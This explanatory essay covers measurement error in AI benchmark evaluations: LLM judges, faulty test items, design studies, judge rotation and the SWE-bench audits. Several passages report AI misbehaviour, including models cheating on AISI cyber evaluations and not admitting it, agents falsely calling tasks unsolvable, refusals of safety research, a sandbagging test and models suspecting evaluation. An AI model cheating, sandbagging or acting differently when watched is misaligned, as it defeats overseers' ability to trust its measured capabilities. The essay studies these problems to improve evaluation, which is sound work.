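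This approach can also explain low agreement. In one example in *Skewed Score*, the graders agreed less than chance would predict: Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of graders, was below zero. Alpha was much higher after the researchers removed each grader's average strictness, because the graders had used different parts of the scale but responded similarly to the answers. Adjusting each grader's scores by a constant would fix most of that disagreement. It wouldn't help if alpha stayed low, because then the graders would disagree about which answers are good.

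All the data in the paper are simulated, so the examples show that the method recovers biases the researchers put in, but they don't show how large the biases of real judges are. A positive length effect doesn't prove that a judge is biased, since longer answers may be better. The useful figure is how much more the judge favours long answers than people do.

The larger limitation is that the analysis uses a person's marks as the standard. That standard is uncertain, since three engineers at Meta called 13 of 58 verdicts arguable. A person can also make the same mistake as the judge. On the six badly described faults, a programmer who grades patches by how closely they resemble the original repair would do so. The analysis would then find no bias because the two agree, and it would miss the error, which lies in the tasks.

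### Finding the bad items

An answer key may be wrong, a description may leave out a requirement, or a test may reject correct work. The results can help reveal such errors, because stronger models should pass a sound item more often than weaker ones. With results from ten models, the engineer can correlate the models' results on each fault with their pass rates on the other 99. A negative correlation means weaker models tend to pass and stronger ones tend to fail, which could happen if the answer key contains a common mistake.

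Sound items can also have negative correlations by chance. If the true correlation for a typical sound item is 0.3, about one sound item in six will have a negative correlation in a sample of ten models. With 100 sound items, that gives about 16 false alarms. The engineer can use the list of flagged items to decide which to read first. If she deleted them all without reading them, she would make the test more uniform but narrow its coverage, which is the mistake behind the attenuation paradox.

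The Stanford AIMS Lab's item diagnostics include a more specific check, called differential item functioning, which compares groups of models with the same overall ability. If one developer's models pass the test item for a particular fault far more often than equally able models from other developers, something other than ability is affecting the result. The fault may have been in that developer's training data, or its wording may happen to suit those models.

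None of these statistics work on an item that every model fails, because its scores don't vary and so can't correlate with anything. The six badly described faults could easily be of this kind, in which case their scores would look the same as those of six very hard faults.

The engineer can tell the two apart by having a programmer solve the item independently. The programmer gets what the agent had, but not the original repair, and the engineer grades the patch as usual. If a working patch fails, the item or its grading is flawed. The engineer withholds the original repair because people who know what a description was meant to say tend not to notice what it leaves out. If the programmer also fails to repair the fault, the result is unclear, because the fault may be hard or impossible to fix.

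Strong models can help find errors in an answer key with less human work. If several of them agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is worth checking. A person still has to decide whether the key is wrong, since models can share a mistake.

In the best-known early audit, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024), experts rechecked 5,700 questions from the MMLU knowledge test, 100 from each of its 57 subjects, and the results were published as MMLU-Redux. Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain errors, and 57% of those in virology. An overall error rate of 6.5% matters little when models score 40%, but when they score above 90%, it is more than half of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

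Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, used a less laborious procedure to build what they called platinum benchmarks. They ran strong models on questions from 15 existing benchmarks, had people inspect the questions on which a model's answer differed from the key, and corrected or removed the faulty ones. The models still made real mistakes on some easy questions, such as school maths problems. Nobody could have been sure of that before the corrections, because the answer keys contained about as many errors as the models' answers.

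This procedure misses any question where the key is wrong and all the models agree with it. It also mostly finds errors that lower scores, because it starts from the models' failures. The same would happen if the engineer read only the 30 failed patches. Correcting each grading error she found would raise the agent's score, while patches that passed undeservedly would still count as passes. She should also read a random sample of the passes.

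Checking a small sample is not enough to show that an evaluation is free of errors. If six of the 100 faults are badly described and she checks 20 at random, she has a 25% chance of seeing none of the six.

Removing bad items can change conclusions about more than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents look better at predicting their own success once the faulty airline tasks are removed. Princeton's *Key Findings* adds that safety scores improve almost universally, probably because these scores count violations such as incorrect charges and refunds. If the answer key wrongly forbids a refund, an agent that correctly pays it appears to have broken a rule. But the comparison drops whole tasks, so some of the improvement could come from dropping tasks that were riskier than the rest. Regrading the same conversations with corrected keys would show how much of the improvement comes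 from fixing the grading.

### Passing without the skill and failing with it

Even with a fair judge and 100 sound faults, the score could mislead the company about the agent's ability. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to report how they checked for several such problems. Reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut that the evaluator didn't intend, inflates the score. So does contamination, in which the model already knows the answer or can look it up. Refusals and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) lower the score.

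Most of the checks involve reading transcripts, the records of what an agent wrote and did. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes 6,390 transcripts, some as long as a novel, from agents based on nine models that attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks. That works out to ten attempts by each model at each task.

The pass rates had hidden several problems. One agent refused 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30% of its attempts. Several often gave up on difficult tasks, claiming in about 30% of their messages that the task could not be solved with the information provided. AISI had told the agents to use a tool on every turn, but two of them did so less than half the time.

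Suppose an agent refuses 10 of 100 attempts and passes 45 of the other 90. Its score is 45%, and its pass rate when it tries is 50%. If it had refused none, it would have scored between 45% and 55%. The middle of that range is a poor guess if the refusals are concentrated on the most dangerous tasks, which may also be the hardest. Reading the transcripts reveals the refusals, but narrowing the range takes another run in which the agent cooperates.

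Refusals also weaken tests of how a model behaves. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave four models the role of a coding assistant in an AI laboratory and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They confirmed none, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part in the research, which gave them fewer opportunities to sabotage it.

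Reward hacking is harder to see because the attempt is scored as a pass. In July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all the institute's cyber capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five tested models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, used shortcuts or prohibited actions, and the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. CyberScoop quotes AISI's finding that models did not reliably admit the behaviour when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning, so the evaluator has to compare what the agent did with what the task allowed.

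A cheated pass doesn't show whether the agent has the skill, because the agent might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had been closed. Counting cheated passes as failures therefore gives a cautious figure for someone who wants to rely on the agent, but possibly too low a figure for someone who wants to know whether it is dangerous. Closing the shortcut and running the task again is better for both purposes.

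### Checking the program that reads the transcripts

Evaluations produce more transcript text than people can read, so evaluators use language models for much of the work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, built a tool that uses language models and searched its past evaluations for cheating with it. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes an open-source program with "scanners" for refusals, for signs that a model knows it is being tested, and for attempts to use tools that the evaluator did not provide.

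AISI's procedure has seven steps. The evaluators decide what they want to know, organise the transcripts and read some of them in full. They then narrow the question to something a scanner can look for, such as a refusal in the agent's messages, and design the scanner. They test it against transcripts that people have labelled, using several people where the label is a matter of opinion. Finally, they act on the result or analyse it further. NIST describes designing and testing a scanner as a loop, in which evaluators use the errors they find in testing to improve the design.

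The test against human labels matters because a scanner is itself a grader. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain cheating, and a scanner detects 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts. It will find 18 of the 20 cheats and raise 49 false alarms, so nearly three quarters of its flags will be wrong. It will classify 95% of the transcripts correctly, but its kappa will be only about 0.4. The scanner would still be useful as a filter, because people would have 67 transcripts to check instead of 1,000. But using it to strike out passes without human checks would do more harm than good.

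If a scanner finds nothing, this shows only that the transcripts contain little of what it was built to recognise. A scanner that detects known kinds of cheating may also miss new ones, which is a reason to keep reading some unflagged transcripts.

Contamination may leave no trace in a transcript, because a model that remembers a repair can present it as if it had worked it out. OpenAI's playbook recommends using private or newly written tasks, and testing whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. Reproducing them is good evidence of contamination, but a model that can't may still have learned the solution without the surrounding text. Faults from the company's own code are safer than public ones as long as that code has never been public. The engineer also has to check that the original repair isn't in the files or version history that the agent can open.

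### Did the test draw out the full ability?

A weak harness or a small budget lowers the score on every run. This matters most when a developer argues that a model can't do something dangerous. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better prompts, tools and harnesses improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

The protocol is a checklist. The evaluators set a baseline, so that they can tell whether a change helped, and run a small pilot. They fix gross failures before subtler ones, check that the agent uses its tools properly, and try prompting methods that could improve its results. They must also avoid data leakage. If the engineer tried 20 prompts on the 100 faults and reported the best score, part of the gain would be luck, so she should choose the prompt on one set of faults and measure its score on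 another. AISI's teams also report the attempts that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

Token budgets can matter as much as prompts. According to the abstract of *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. One range was a corporate network with 32 steps, and the other was an industrial control system with seven. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI. Performance grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, meaning that each tenfold increase added about the same amount, and it had not levelled off at the largest budget.

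When a test caps a model's budget, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Evaluators can check whether the cap matters by raising the budget and seeing whether the score changes. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, considers a raw score adequate if extra spending hardly changes it. Otherwise, it thinks the measure has to account for spending.

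The error also affects comparisons between models. AISI later varied the budget on seven benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do*, success rates rose by up to 25%, and newer models gained more than older ones. If the company gives this year's and last year's agents the same small budget, it will probably underestimate how much the agent has improved. A fixed budget is still reasonable for a buyer who intends to spend exactly that much.

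Researchers can't rule out a better elicitation method, however many they try, but they can test methods on models whose abilities they already know. *The Elicitation Game* does this with models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If a method fails to bring out that ability, it can't be trusted to find one that nobody knows about. Even a method that succeeds may fail on a real model, whose abilities were not hidden in the same way.

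### Models that recognise a test

Some models show signs of knowing that they are being evaluated. If a model behaves differently as a result, its score doesn't accurately reflect how it behaves elsewhere. The clues that reveal the test are usually the same on every run, so averaging over more runs doesn't remove the error. The score can be too low if the model hides an ability in a capability test, or too high if it behaves unusually well in a safety test.

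According to OpenAI's playbook, Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Apollo gave the model questions in a context suggesting that a high score might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release, and compared the results with matched samples without this context. A sandbagging model would score lower when those consequences applied. GPT-5.5 did not, and it scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task.

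Apollo also read the model's reasoning. It found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment (here, its honesty and obedience) in 52% of the samples with the threatening condition and in none of the comparison samples. So the model may have answered correctly because it would always do so, or because it recognised a test of honesty and behaved accordingly.

The correct answers rule out sandbagging on these questions under these conditions. Nearly all the answers were correct, so the model must have answered correctly in nearly all of the 48% of samples where its reasoning showed no clear signs of suspicion. This somewhat favours the first of the two explanations, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. A version of the test that the model didn't recognise as a test would give more convincing evidence, though evaluators would again have to judge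 from its reasoning whether the model suspected a test.

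## How does a measured error change the next design?

Now that the engineer has an estimate for each source of error, she has to decide how to spend her next budget. Generalizability theory has a second stage for this, called a design study or D-study. It uses the variance components from one set of results to calculate how reliable other designs would be, including ones nobody has run.

An evaluator starts with a small pilot that varies everything that might affect the scores, using, say, ten models, thirty faults and three judges. She estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, then uses those estimates to predict the error of every design within her budget. She runs the design with the lowest predicted error, checks whether the scores are as steady as predicted, and uses the new results to improve her estimates for the next round.

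### Three hundred gradings

Suppose the company wants to rank its models and can pay for 300 gradings of each. Its judges now give marks from 1 to 5 instead of a pass or a fail. The pilot yields a component of 0.04 for real differences between models, 0.20 for the model-by-item interaction, 0.01 for the model-by-grader interaction (judges favouring particular models) and 0.30 for the residual. If every grader marks every item, then

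reliability = models / (models + model-by-item / items + model-by-grader / graders + residual / (items × graders))

The formula divides each error component by the number of conditions over which the design averages it. Here are five ways to spend the 300 gradings:

| Items | Graders | Error from items | Error from graders | Residual error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 0.0007 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.77 |
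| 150 | 2 | 0.0013 | 0.0050 | 0.0010 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0033 | 0.0010 | 0.86 |
| 75 | 4 | 0.0027 | 0.0025 | 0.0010 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.0067 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.82 |

The model-by-grader component is by far the smallest of the four, but it adds the most error in the first design because there is only one grader, so it isn't averaged down. With one grader, the reliability could never exceed 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01), or 0.80, even with a million faults. The best split makes the errors from items and graders about equal. Designs near that split are almost as good, so she can find a sensible one without precise estimates of the components.

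The table counts only gradings, but the agent also has to produce the patches. If one run of the agent costs as much as ten gradings, the first design costs 3,300 units and the third only 1,300, although the third is more reliable. For 3,300 units she could have ten graders mark each of 165 faults, with a reliability of 0.94. So when runs are expensive, it makes sense to grade each one several times, if she can find ten good enough graders.

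Two details can make the calculation wrong. All the judges mark the same attempt, so any luck in that attempt counts as model-by-item variance, and only more faults or more runs reduce it. The formula is also for rankings. For a decision about a threshold, she has to add the variance components for item difficulty and judges' strictness.

To check the prediction for the third design, she could test the same ten models with 100 other faults and three other judges. If the prediction is right, the two sets of scores should correlate at about 0.86. But with only ten models, the measured correlation could fall anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97 by chance, so the test could show that the prediction is badly wrong but couldn't confirm that it's accurate.

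### Judges before items

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies design studies to evaluations that use language models and calls the approach "total evaluation error". The approach treats items, prompt wordings, judges, temperature and repeated calls as separate sources of error and adds a term for most pairs of them.

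The main demonstration uses AILuminate, a benchmark from the consortium MLCommons that tests whether models respond safely to hazardous requests. Four models answered 36 requests, which left 141 replies after three refusals were dropped. Three LLM judges then rated each reply as safe or unsafe, with several wordings of their instructions. They called 94% of the replies safe and disagreed mostly about the rest. These are the largest contributions to the error variance of the overall safe rate:

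| Source | Share of the variance of the mean |
|---|---|
| Judges' average strictness | 43.8% |
| Differences between replies within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Reply-by-judge interaction | 16.7% |
| Wording-by-judge interaction | 12.4% |
| Wording alone | under 0.5% |

Messing used the components to predict the standard error of 360 designs. Compared with the usual design of one judge and one wording, three judges with three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with three judges, five wordings and eight repetitions, would cost 120 times as much as the usual one and lower the error by only another 5%. An evaluator who can't spend more could lower the error by 9% by using extra judges and fewer replies. These are all predictions from the formula, and nobody ran the 360 designs to check them.

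The small share for wording in the table applies to the full design, which averages over five wordings and three judges. Calculated back from the published shares, the wording-by-judge interaction would be the largest source of error in an evaluation with one judge and one wording, at roughly two fifths of the variance. Changing the wording barely affects the average across all judges, but it can considerably change an individual judge's scores. By the same calculation, using three judges with one wording would cut that evaluation's standard error by about 40% for three times the cost, while using one judge with three wordings would cut it by about 20%. Adding judges therefore reduces error more, but an evaluator limited to one judge should at least vary the wording of its instructions.

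### Why more items help when judges disagree

Adding items helps even when the judges disagree, because most of their disagreement concerns particular replies. For example, one judge is strict about a reply on self-harm and lenient about one on weapons, while another does the reverse. Over many replies these differences largely cancel, even if there is only one judge. Adding replies doesn't change the judge's average strictness, so that source of error remains.

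In the AILuminate figures, the reply-by-judge variance in a single rating is about 54 times the variance in judges' average strictness. Averaging over 141 replies divides the reply-by-judge variance by 141 but doesn't reduce the strictness variance, so strictness becomes the larger source of error in the mean. With one judge, the two sources are equal at about 54 replies. An evaluator with 20 replies would therefore benefit from adding more, while one with 500 should add another judge.

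An earlier version of the paper recommended adding items first. There, the interaction between items and judges made up 44% of the variation in single ratings, and doubling the items would have cut the variance of the mean by 39%. Its formula had no term for the judges' average strictness, so it mostly counted disagreement that extra items reduce. With the revised shares of variation, doubling the items would cut the variance by only about a fifth. The revision seems right to me on the main point, because an evaluator who wants a safe rate that doesn't depend on the judge has to account for strictness.

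Adding items narrows the usual confidence interval but doesn't reduce the error from the choice of judge and wording. In a simulation from the earlier version, the usual 95% interval contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 items and 5% of the time with 2,000. Messing had enlarged some of the error components to make the effect visible, so in real evaluations the interval will usually contain the true value more often. For the real safety and ideology data, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

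### What three judges can tell

The largest share in the AILuminate table is estimated from only three judges. If the strictness of judges in general follows a bell curve, the true variance between them could be anywhere from about a quarter of the estimate to about forty times it. The combined share of the judge terms was 73% with all three judges, and stayed between 68% and 83% when any one of them was left out. No single judge is therefore responsible for the result, but we can't tell from this how a fourth judge would change it.

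Other panels did give different results. For the earlier version, Messing had three panels of three judges rate the same 24 safety items. The item-by-judge interaction made up 24% of the variation in single ratings for a panel of mixed ability, 28% for openly available models and 61% for leading commercial ones. The better judges agreed less, contrary to what one might expect. With only 24 items and three judges per panel, this is weak evidence about strong judges in general, but it is a reason to be wary of using variance components estimated from someone else's panel.

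Messing therefore treats the judges as a deliberate choice rather than a sample, and recommends the method as a diagnostic tool rather than a mechanical rule. If the company will always use the same three judges and only wants their average judgment, their differences in strictness don't count as error. If it wants a result that would hold with other judges, three are enough to show that there is a problem but not to measure its size.

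A small pilot can correctly rank the components of variance by size. On a task in which judges rated the political leaning of texts, a 30-item subset of the data, which cost about $16 in fees, gave the same ranking as the full set of 54,000 ratings. Its prediction of the full design's variance was within 6% when judges compared two texts, but 26% too low when they rated one text at a time. The subset came from the full data, so a separate pilot might be less accurate.

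Ratings and comparisons also needed different designs. Using a single judge raised the variance by 23% with ratings and by 101% with comparisons, so the engineer needs a new pilot if she changes how her judges give their marks.

### Closer to the truth, or only steadier?

A design study predicts only how much a score would vary. Three further results bear on whether the recommended designs are also more accurate.

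MMLU has an answer key, so it needs no judge. Messing compared three ways to use the same number of calls on a pool of 200 questions: asking each question three times, asking as many different questions as possible, and following the design study. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so the design-study approach also added questions first and varied the prompt's wording only after the pool ran out. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the design-study approach at every budget. Adding only questions stopped reducing the error once the pool ran out, and at larger budgets the design-study approach had about half as much error.

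The error therefore halves only once the evaluator has run out of questions. Before then, the two better approaches do nearly the same thing. The gain also assumes that the evaluator wants the average score across wordings, whose individual scores ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. Testing other wordings doesn't help an evaluator who cares about one fixed wording.

The other two checks compared the LLM judges with people. On Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two answers, allocating calls according to the design study raised the judges' agreement with the voters by 5.5 percentage points per match. In the earlier version, nine people classified 50 texts about state institutions, and three LLM judges did the same under 45 configurations. A single configuration agreed with the human majority 76.3% of the time on average, and averaging over judges and temperatures raised this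 to 80.2%.

More usefully, that second check showed that the judges' verdicts matched the human majority on all the texts where the verdicts hardly varied between configurations, on 79% of the middle group and on only 55% of the texts where they varied most. With 50 texts, each group has about 17, so these percentages are rough. But they suggest an inexpensive change to the company's evaluation, in which the engineer lets the judges decide the patches they agree on and gives the disputed ones to a programmer.

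Averaging also makes an evaluation harder to exploit. If a developer submits ten equally good variants of a model and publishes the best result, that result will be about 1.5 standard deviations above their average by luck alone. In a simulation based on the ideology ratings, this raised the published score by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. Messing estimates that using several judges and wordings reduces the possible gain by about 43%. It doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share, which a developer could still train a model to exploit.

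### Letting judges take turns

Having five judges grade every item normally costs five times as much as having one. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra cost by rotating the judges so that each item is graded only once. The first judge grades items 1, 6, 11 and so on, and the second grades items 2, 7, 12 and so on. The method shuffles the items first so that no judge gets all the questions of one kind.

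Suppose the company's five judges differ from their common average by +6, +2, 0, −3 and −5 marks out of 100. If the engineer picks one of them for all 100 patches, the average mark will typically be off by 3.8. If she picks a judge at random for each patch, the differences mostly cancel and the typical error falls to 0.4. If the judges take turns, each marks 20 patches and the differences cancel exactly. Most of the improvement comes from using several judges, and taking turns removes the small remaining error.

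Zhu and colleagues used five language models as both candidates and judges. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, the judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's score when there was one judge and one answer per question. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, which had the lowest average score from the panel, tied for first when it was the judge.

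They then drew 5,000 small evaluations from the full data, each with five judge calls per question, and compared the rankings with that of the full panel:

| Assignment of judges | How often the top model differed from the panel's |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges on one answer | 27% |
| Rotation | 20% |

Rotation also lowered the variance of the scores by 27% to 40% compared with random judges. The changes in the top model are less serious because the two best models' published scores, averaged over the five judges, differ by only about 0.03 points on a ten-point scale. On MindEval, which simulates mental health conversations, the gaps between models were wider. The top model there changed in 20% of the draws with a single judge and never changed with any of the three ways of using several judges.

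The comparison counts judge calls but not the cost of generating answers. With five calls per question, rotation needs five new answers, while the all-judges design needs one. The extra answers hardly matter for a chatbot. But for a coding agent whose runs cost ten times as much as a grading, five runs with one grading each cost 55 units, while one run with five gradings costs 15. On MT-Bench, the two designs were equally precise for two of the models because the quality of their answers varied so little. The engineer benefits most clearly from the simplest version, with one run and one judge per fault, because it costs no more than what she does now.

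Rotation only brings the score to the panel's average, so if all five judges prefer long answers, the average is still biased toward long answers. A judge's preference for its own answers keeps a fifth of its effect. Rotation cancels differences in the judges' average strictness, but an unusually harsh verdict on one patch still affects the score.

### Choosing benchmarks by signal and noise

A measured error can guide the choice of items or of the whole benchmark, as well as how many items the engineer uses and who grades them. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *Signal and Noise* for developers who train small models to decide how to train a large one. A developer with two possible training datasets trains a small model on each, then trains the large model on the dataset whose small model scored higher on a benchmark. The benchmark is useful if large models trained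 on the two datasets would rank in the same order as the small ones.

The study, from the Allen Institute for AI, defines signal as the gap between the best and worst scores among models trained with similar amounts of computation, divided by the average score. Noise is how much one model's score varies near the end of its training, when it has almost stopped improving. It is calculated as the standard deviation of the scores of the last few checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), again divided by the average. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, a small model's accuracy ranged over 1.7 points within its last 30 checkpoints. Measuring this noise takes little extra work because the checkpoints already exist. On benchmarks where it is large, scores also vary more when developers repeat the training with another random seed.

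Heineman and colleagues used models trained on 25 data sets and measured the share of the 300 possible pairs that ranked in the same order at a small size and at one billion parameters. The ratio of signal to noise predicted this share better than either did alone, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks. They chose the definition of signal that worked best out of more than 20, which would normally inflate the correlation. But the second-best definition, the standard deviation divided by the mean, did almost as well, so the choice probably made little difference.

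They then tried three ways to improve the ratio:

| Change | Effect on the share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Keep only the best 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects | +2.6 points |
| Average the scores of the last checkpoints | +2.4 points for the average of 30 benchmarks |
| Score the probability of the correct answer | +6.7 points for the average of 30 benchmarks |

The third change helped most. It measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length, instead of checking whether the model gets the answer right. Small models fail nearly every hard mathematics problem, so their accuracy barely distinguishes them, but better ones still assign a higher probability to the correct solution. On Minerva MATH, a collection of such problems, the share of pairs in the right order rose from 51%, roughly chance, to 90%. The share rose on 90% of all benchmarks.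 The method requires access to the model's probabilities and a written answer to score, so it is of little use for evaluating an agent that can repair a fault in many ways.

Averaging checkpoints takes almost no extra work, but the gains on single benchmarks were mostly a point or less, and results on a few were slightly worse.

### Is the evidence for dropping subjects good enough?

The case for keeping only some subjects is weaker than the other two. A gain of 2.6 points is about eight pairs out of 300, and the pairs aren't independent, because each of the 25 data sets appears in 24 of them. Heineman and colleagues don't describe a separate group of models for the test, so they seem to have used the same models to choose the subjects and to test that choice. This is less circular than it could be, because the ratio doesn't use the order of the large models. But 16 subjects is one point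 on a curve that already shows the results, and a point picked for its good result will look better than it is. Choosing the subjects with half of the data sets and testing them on the other half would show whether the gain is real.

They also suggest that a low ratio may indicate faulty questions. This is plausible, since a wrong answer key blurs the difference between good and bad models, but the evidence is weak. According to MMLU-Redux, the corrected version by Gema and colleagues, 20 MMLU subjects have errors in at least 5% of their questions. Ten of these are among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratio. If the relabelling covered all 57 subjects, chance alone would put 20 × 20/57, or about seven, in both groups, and an overlap of ten or more would happen by chance about 7.5% of the time.

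There is better evidence about benchmark size. Random subsets of most benchmarks became more useful as they grew to about 1,000 questions, and some gained little beyond that. A set of 1,000 easy science questions put more pairs of models in the right order than all of MMLU did, and a benchmark of 33,000 machine-written questions was among the noisiest. Adding questions reduces sampling error, but it doesn't help much if the new questions are poor at telling models apart.

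### Fewer items, matched to the model

According to the formula for test information, 19 items that a model passes half the time measure its ability as precisely as 100 items that it passes 95% of the time.

*Fluid Benchmarking* (2025), by several of the same researchers, uses this to give each model its own test, as some computerised school exams do for each pupil. It first uses earlier models' results to estimate how difficult each item is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A new model then answers one item at a time, and after each answer the method updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the most informative item for that level. On MMLU, this gave lower variance and higher validity than random selection while using fifty times fewer items. The higher validity came mainly from reporting an estimated ability instead of a percentage of correct answers,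 and the lower variance from choosing items adaptively.

The approach has drawbacks. It needs results from many earlier models, which the company doesn't have for its own faults. Two models are no longer tested on the same items, so the engineer can't make a simple paired comparison. The approach also assumes that the items are hard or easy in much the same order for every model, which is doubtful for a new model with unusual strengths.

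Other methods pick one small subset of the benchmark and use it to test every model. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) evaluates these methods by measuring how far apart two models must be on the full benchmark before the subset reliably puts them in the same order. Earlier work had mostly tested whether a short test predicts the full score on average. With ten items, no method could reliably rank models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, or 4 points apart on BIG-Bench Hard. Ranking similar models often took about 250 items, and at that size random selection did about as well as the more sophisticated methods.

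By Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, the measured difference between two models that score near 50% has a standard error of about 16 points with ten random items and 3 points with 250. If the true difference is 3.5 points, a ten-item test puts the models in the right order about 59% of the time, compared with 87% for 250 items. Choosing the items carefully can improve on this, but a ten-item test would need a large improvement to rank such close models reliably. Short tests are good enough for detecting a failed training run or separating models that differ by 20 points.

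### Items that separate today's models

All of these selection methods favour items on which current models differ. They drop items that every model passes or every model fails, because those items don't help rank the models. The remaining test ranks current models more precisely but covers less, which can lower validity even as reliability rises, an effect called the attenuation paradox.

Variance components can't show whether a benchmark has lost coverage of what it is meant to measure. Messing describes a toxicity benchmark that covers slurs but omits coded hate speech, which would give precise estimates of only part of the problem. Similarly, 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects may rank training data sets better than all 57 do, but a score on those 16 no longer measures general knowledge. If the engineer kept the 30 faults that best separate her ten models, those faults might all come from the two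 programs where the models happen to differ most.

The best choice of benchmarks also changes with model size. Heineman and colleagues calculated the ratio for models of four sizes. For SocialIQA, which tests everyday social reasoning, it fell from 8.7 among the smallest models to 2.0 among the largest. For a set of 500 mathematics problems, it was 0.9 among the smallest models, lower than for nearly all the other benchmarks, but 4.5 at the next size up. A developer who dropped the mathematics problems because of their low ratio among the smallest models would have needed them again at the next size.

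The engineer can limit the damage by fixing how many faults must come from each program and each type of repair, and selecting for precision only within those groups. Once or twice a year, she can also run the full set on models that played no part in the selection and check whether the short version ranks them in the same order. She should keep the faults that no model can repair in a reserve and try them on every new model. In a test for dangerous capabilities, those are the items to watch most closely, because the evaluators are looking for the first success on one of them.

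## What happened when benchmarks were audited and revised?

Three well-known evaluations were publicly corrected in 2026: the coding benchmark SWE-bench, the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and METR's time horizon, which summarizes a model's results on many tasks as the length of task the model can complete. In each case, someone measured an error and then changed the evaluation or stopped recommending it.

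### Ninety-three developers check SWE-bench

SWE-bench resembles the company's evaluation of 100 faults, except that programs grade the work. Each task comes from a reported fault that the maintainers of a Python project later repaired. The agent gets the report and the code, and its patch has to pass two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone, and the other checks that nothing else broke. The maintainers wrote these tests to check their own repair, so the tests can reject a different repair that also works.

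In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a user had reported that one setting of a function had no effect. The hidden test required the function to issue a warning with the exact wording that the maintainers had settled on in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

OpenAI had 93 developers check 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how much the description left out and how likely the tests were to reject a valid repair. OpenAI dropped any task that one of the three rated 2 or 3, along with tasks that had other serious faults. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the roughly 540 that remained became SWE-bench Verified.

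GPT-4o's score with the best harness rose from 16% to 33.2%. The surviving tasks might have been easier, so OpenAI also compared tasks that the developers expected to take equally long. Scores rose within these groups too, most clearly among the quicker tasks, which had the most data. The filter also discarded many usable tasks. If GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the surviving third and 16% overall, it must have solved about 8% of the tasks that OpenAI dropped. OpenAI knew the filter was probably too strict but preferred losing good tasks to keeping bad ones.

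### What three reviewers missed

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

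The auditors found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular detail of the original fix. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working patch that used a different name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the maintainers had fixed three bugs at once and the tests covered all three. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

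Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, and the true share may be higher because the audit left out 362 tasks. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% of Verified was flawed, mainly because three people had checked every task. All 82 had passed that check, although unfair tests were one of the two problems the reviewers were looking for. The later audit had at least twice as many reviewers per task, and the auditors used o3's failures to decide where to look.

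OpenAI also found an error in the opposite direction. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, though its description didn't, and GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to make them recall it. A judge rated how much each model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

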